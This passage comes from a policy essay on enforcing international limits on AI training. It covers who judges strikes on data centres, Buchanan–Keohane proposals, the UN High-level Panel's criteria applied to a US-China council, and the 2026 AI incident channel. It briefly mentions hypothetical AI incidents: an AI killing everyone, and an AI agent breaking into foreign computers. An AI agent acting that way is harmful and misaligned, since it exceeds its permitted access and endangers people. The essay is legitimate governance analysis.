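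The scheme suits AI less well. After a strike, reviewers might establish that a training run had exceeded the legal limit, but they could not show whether the finished system would have killed anyone. If opponents blocked a strike and the AI then killed everyone, nobody would be left to punish them. So the penalties would fall mainly on attackers, who might respond by acting outside the agreement. If attackers had to put down a deposit before striking, payable to the victims if the accusation proved false, at least nobody would have to collect money from a great power afterwards.

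In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), the philosopher Steven Lee raised the more basic objection that the scheme does not explain how a state can become liable to attack for aggression that others only expect. Lee is right that good procedure cannot supply a missing justification. It can only make governments less likely to act on false evidence or for selfish reasons.

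In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), Buchanan and Keohane later doubted the coalition of democracies for two reasons. Democratic leaders answer to their own voters and may discount harm to foreigners, and China and Russia would probably see such a coalition as a hostile alliance. The paper is about interventions to protect human rights and elected governments, but both reasons also apply to AI. A coalition that excluded China could hardly judge evidence for an AI agreement that depends on China.

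### Could the United States and China judge themselves?

In 2003 Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, set up a High-level Panel on how the UN should respond to new threats. In its December 2004 report, *A More Secure World*, the panel rejected preventive force by a single state acting without the Security Council, warning that "allowing one to so act is to allow all". It said that a state with good arguments and evidence should take them to the Council. The panel also proposed five questions for the Council to ask before authorising force. The UN's 2005 summit did not adopt them, but they are a useful test for the two-member council in the November version of the MIRI draft.

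| Criterion | Question | Problem for a US-China council |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of threat | Is the danger clear and serious enough to justify force? | Much of the evidence would come from the two members' own spies |
| Proper purpose | Is the main aim to stop the threat? | Each member gains if a competitor loses its data centres |
| Last resort | Are there good grounds to think that peaceful means would fail? | A member in a hurry would be judging its own patience |
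| Proportional means | Is this the least force that would work? | Neither member could overrule the other's choice of targets |
| Balance of consequences | Is force likely to do less harm than inaction? | Countries without a seat might suffer most of the retaliation |

Either member could also block a finding against itself, because the council decides by consensus. If the two bombed a data centre together, they would be judging their own attack. Each might also approve the other's strikes in return for approval of its own.

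Courts usually remove a judge who has an interest in the case. In a council of two great powers, that would leave the other power as the only judge, so the review needs outsiders.

In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, Keohane says that people can hold the powerful to account only if they have the relevant information and can impose penalties. The November draft meets neither condition for ordinary members. Only the United States and China are guaranteed everything the technical body learns, and the other members cannot penalise either country through the council.

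A separate panel of scientists and lawyers from countries without a seat on the council could meet the first condition. It would see the sealed file, visit the bombed site and publish its findings without the council's permission. The chemical weapons regime offers a precedent. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of an inquiry that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the treaty's own inspectorate identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. No single government could stop the inspectorate from publishing its findings, though it had no power to punish anyone.

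The United States and China would be more likely to accept a panel that established facts than one that imposed penalties. Even that would be a considerable concession, because the panel might need to see secret intelligence. If it couldn't see that intelligence, other countries would have little reason to trust a finding that either government had acted properly.

### The new incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to AI. Neither government's statement mentions a ban on ASI.

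On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would take the dialogue further. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has announced any arrangement for sharing evidence of a suspected violation or inspecting a site.

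The channel's likely purpose is also different. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Governments would therefore be reporting accidents they already knew about, but a dispute over a secret training run starts with an accusation that the host country may deny.

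The channel could still prevent some mistakes. If American satellites detected an unexplained surge of power at a Chinese data centre, officials could ask about it within hours, and technical staff who already knew each other might settle the matter. Agreed testing methods would also help both sides interpret results the same way. But an answer from the accused government is not independent evidence. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship currently allows, so the two governments are unlikely to let outsiders check such answers soon.
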